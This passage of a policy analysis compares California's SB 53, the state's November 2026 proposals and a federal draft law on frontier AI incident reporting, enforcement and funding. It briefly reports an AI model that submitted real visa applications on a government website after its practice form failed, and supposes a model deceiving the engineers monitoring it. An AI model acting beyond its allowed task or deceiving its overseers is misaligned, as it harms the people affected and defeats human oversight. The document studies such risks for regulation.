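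The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53 includes no comparable power. The report further recommends restoring whistleblower protection for contractors and extending it to former employees, so that the Attorney General could hear from more people.

Newsom's term ends in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, a former Attorney General, will handle most of this. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom planned another executive order for the second week of December so that agencies could begin preparing for laws that had not yet passed. He said four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on." Becerra could call a special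 session of the Legislature, which would allow new laws to take effect sooner.

Newsom also asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

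### The three arrangements side by side

| Function | SB 53 (in force) | California's November proposals | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Cal OES, within 15 days; most kinds of incident require actual harm | More kinds of incident; 48 hours for critical ones | CAISI, within 15 days; no injury required |
| Review | Cal OES must review developers' reports | Cal OES also investigates after a shutdown order | CAISI must review developers' reports |
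| Referral | Cal OES may send reports to the Attorney General | Auditors give state regulators unredacted findings | Auditors report to CAISI; state attorneys general can opt in to copies of incident reports |
| Penalty | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers | Adds shutdown orders and loss of auditors' licences | US Attorney General and participating states can seek up to $1 million per violation per day |
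| Public reporting | Separate yearly reports on incidents and employee disclosures | No change among the main recommendations | Yearly report on incidents; summaries of audits |
| Verification | Voluntary | Mandatory, by state-licensed auditors | Mandatory for large developers every six months, by CAISI-licensed auditors |
| Resources | Perhaps low millions of dollars a year for Cal OES; at least low hundreds of thousands for the Department of Justice if it hires enforcement staff | A surcharge on auditors' fees, to fund the CalCompute public computing cluster | $100 million a year authorized for all of CAISI's work, plus fees |

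The state figures are estimates made before SB 53 passed, not appropriations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned in September 2025 that Cal OES might face significant one-time costs to build the reporting system. It expected the Department of Technology to spend perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars a year reviewing the definitions.

All these estimates assumed the narrow definition of an incident. If California made dozens of loss-of-control incidents reportable and set up a shutdown program, Cal OES would need a larger budget. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

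CAISI's $100 million is much larger than these figures, but it would have to pay for 27 duties. Spending 3% of it on incident reports would come to $3 million a year, roughly what the Legislature expected Cal OES to spend. CAISI would still have an advantage, because its other work would give it testing equipment and staff that could help with a difficult report.

### The late report under the federal draft

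In the earlier example, a large frontier developer discovered on 1 March that a loss of control had injured someone but did not report it until 25 March. The report is nine days late under both SB 53 and the federal draft. Under California's 48-hour proposal, it would be due on 3 March and therefore 22 days late.

CAISI would find it as hard as Cal OES to notice on 16 March that a report was missing. But under the federal draft, the auditor might find messages at the next audit showing that engineers knew about the injury on 1 March. Those messages would be strong evidence against a company that claimed to have confirmed the injury only on 10 March. California's Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to get them.

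The daily penalties would matter even more if the company were considering not filing at all. Filing on 25 March would cap its penalty at $9 million. If it had still filed nothing when an auditor found the omission on 14 June, 90 days after the deadline, the maximum would be $90 million. Under SB 53, the maximum would probably be $1 million in either case. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything near $90 million for one missing report, but the company could not rule it out.

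The outcome would also depend on whether the company had released the model before the loss of control. If the model was still in training, the federal draft would probably suspend the duty to report to Cal OES, leaving only the federal report. If the model had been released, the company would probably have to file both reports. California could then seek its own penalty under SB 53 and also take part in federal enforcement.

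The draft sets no deadline for the regulations on sharing copies, so California might not see the report in the first year or two. It also leaves unclear whether CAISI would have to refer an incident report to the US Attorney General just because the report was late.

### Technical expertise and classified information

CAISI knows much more about frontier models than Cal OES does. According to CSIS, Microsoft and xAI have joined the companies that let CAISI test models before release. If one of those companies reported that a model had deceived the engineers monitoring it, CAISI might already have tested the same model and could judge whether the behaviour was new, while Cal OES would have only a short description of the incident.

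Access to classified information would help most when a foreign government was involved. If someone stole a model's weights, an intelligence agency might know who had them and what the thieves intended to do. It could share that information with a federal office much more easily than with a state one.

Cal OES does have some relevant expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, has since joined the agency. The report's list of contributors also shows that another writer has moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI, so the state has to compete with very wealthy employers for the same people.

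State officials can sometimes receive classified information, because a federal program dating from 2010 allows them to obtain security clearances. Cal OES's director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, is also the state's Homeland Security Advisor, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Governor Announces New AI Cyber Defense Program to Protect California’s Critical Infrastructure*. But a clearance does not oblige federal agencies to share anything, and they may be less willing to help a state that is fighting the administration over AI.

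It is also uncertain how much secret information CAISI itself would see. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told it to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with defence and intelligence agencies. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report incidents. The federal office with access to secret information may therefore not be the one that the Great American AI Act puts in charge.

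Federal expertise is a good reason for a federal office to read incident reports, but not a reason for California to stop reading them, especially if CAISI could advise Cal OES on the difficult ones.

### One federal filing or several state filings

A company dealing with a dangerous model should spend its time containing it. If California, New York and Illinois each have their own rules, the company's lawyers have to decide whether the same event meets each state's definition. They may draft three slightly different accounts, and any difference could later look like a false statement. A single federal filing would avoid this and give one office a complete national record.

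This burden is probably small for frontier developers, since California's form has only four items and they have the resources to complete several like it. Cal OES could also use designation to accept a federal filing in place of the state form.

A federal law would not reduce the number of filings to one. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. Australia is also planning incident reports.

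The European example also shows the risk of relying on one recipient. If California's definition had applied everywhere, perhaps no government would have had a right to a report about the break-in. The federal draft's definition is broader, but Congress could narrow it during negotiations, as California's Legislature did.

Most of the benefit could come from a common form. A company would describe the incident once and send the same document to each government, and each would decide whether the incident met its own threshold. Hoefer similarly argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. Deadlines would still be difficult, because a company would have to meet the shortest one.

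### An Attorney General who does not answer to the President

The Trump administration has opposed most state regulation of AI. Its AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and the Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws. Under the federal draft, the same department would decide whether to sue a developer over a late report. California's voters elect the state's Attorney General, so he can bring a case that the President would rather avoid.

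Bonta's suit against OpenAI is evidence that this independence has some value. In November 2025 he also joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general, including those of Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana, who opposed an attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill. In its letter, described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’ Authority*, the coalition argued that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new approaches.

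An elected official also has political interests, and may prefer a famous defendant to an obscure one, or a dramatic hacking case to a missing quarterly summary that matters more. California also depends heavily on the companies the Attorney General would be suing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An Attorney General who hoped to become Governor might therefore hesitate to ask a court to restrict either company.

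The federal government can also be strict. CSIS reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the administration considered reviewing models before release but settled for a voluntary program. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This restricted Anthropic's business far more than a $1 million penalty would.

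Even so, the argument for an independent Attorney General seems stronger than the reply. A federal administration can act forcefully in one case and ignore the next, and the draft would let it take priority over a state that wanted to sue. The case for state enforcement also does not depend on who is President. A future administration might be strict with AI companies while a future Attorney General of California was friendly to them, and having both would still be useful.

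### Whether enforcement would drive companies away from CAISI

CAISI's testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies may give CAISI early access to a model because they expect technical advice in return, and they could end that access if its findings began to appear in lawsuits. Under the federal draft, CAISI would not sue anyone itself but would pass on evidence of violations, so companies might still worry that its findings would be used against them.

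Some evidence suggests that companies share more when they choose to. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise filling in a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which went through. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. By contrast, OpenAI gave Bonta very little in response to his subpoena, according to his complaint.

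But Bonta's inquiry seems to have produced information that voluntary disclosure had not. OpenAI allegedly admitted more losses of control to his office than outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A company that cooperates voluntarily can also decide what to leave out, as OpenAI did when it limited the independent investigation of the break-in.

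The Super Intelligence Force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, although no statute requires them to report to it. Companies may comply voluntarily because the federal government can restrict their exports, buy from their rivals or support a tougher law. If so, giving CAISI some formal duties might not change their behaviour much.

Congress could reduce the conflict by limiting how the government uses what companies disclose, as it did in 2022 for cyberattack reports. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended similar limits in its final report on AI, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). CAISI could also assign voluntary testing and incident reports to different staff, with separate records. This would be sensible even under the present draft, because a tester who learns of a late report during a voluntary test should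 know in advance what to do with that information.

### Federal reports and state lawsuits

Under a compromise, a federal office would receive the reports and state attorneys general would keep the power to sue. Companies would file once, technical experts would read the reports, and a President who disliked regulation could not prevent enforcement.

Congress has used a similar arrangement for medical records since 2009. Hospitals and insurers report large data breaches to the US Department of Health and Human Services, and state attorneys general can sue over violations of the federal privacy rules. Less than a year after states gained this power, Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, sued the insurer Health Net. The company had lost a disk drive containing the records of about 446,000 people in the state and waited about six months to notify them. It settled for $250,000.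 Blumenthal is now a US senator and a sponsor of one of the federal AI bills.

Under the Great American AI Act, participating states could sue, but a federal case would take priority over theirs. The medical privacy law also bars a state from suing while a federal case over the same violation is pending. That rule is easier to accept when the federal government supports the law it is enforcing.

The middle course would work in California only if Bonta received the reports automatically and promptly. If he had to wait for CAISI to refer a late report, the federal system would have the same weakness as SB 53. Intelligence agencies could remove classified details from his copy without hiding the filing date or the company's name.

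Federal priority would also need limits. Congress could give the US Attorney General 60 days to bring a case and then let a state proceed, and could require a judge to approve any settlement that would end the state's claim. Companies would object that 50 attorneys general might interpret the same duty differently. They have some reason to worry, since at least eight states are already suing OpenAI over its chatbots' effects on users, according to the Associated Press. But those suits concern a product used by millions of people, while very few companies would have to file frontier incident reports. Allowing only one state to sue over each late report would probably address the concern.

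Cal OES would fit less easily into this plan. It would no longer receive the reports first. Unless it got copies, it could not investigate after a shutdown order or warn a water company about an AI agent attacking its network. Congress could fix this by requiring that each participating state's copy go to both its attorney general and its emergency agency.
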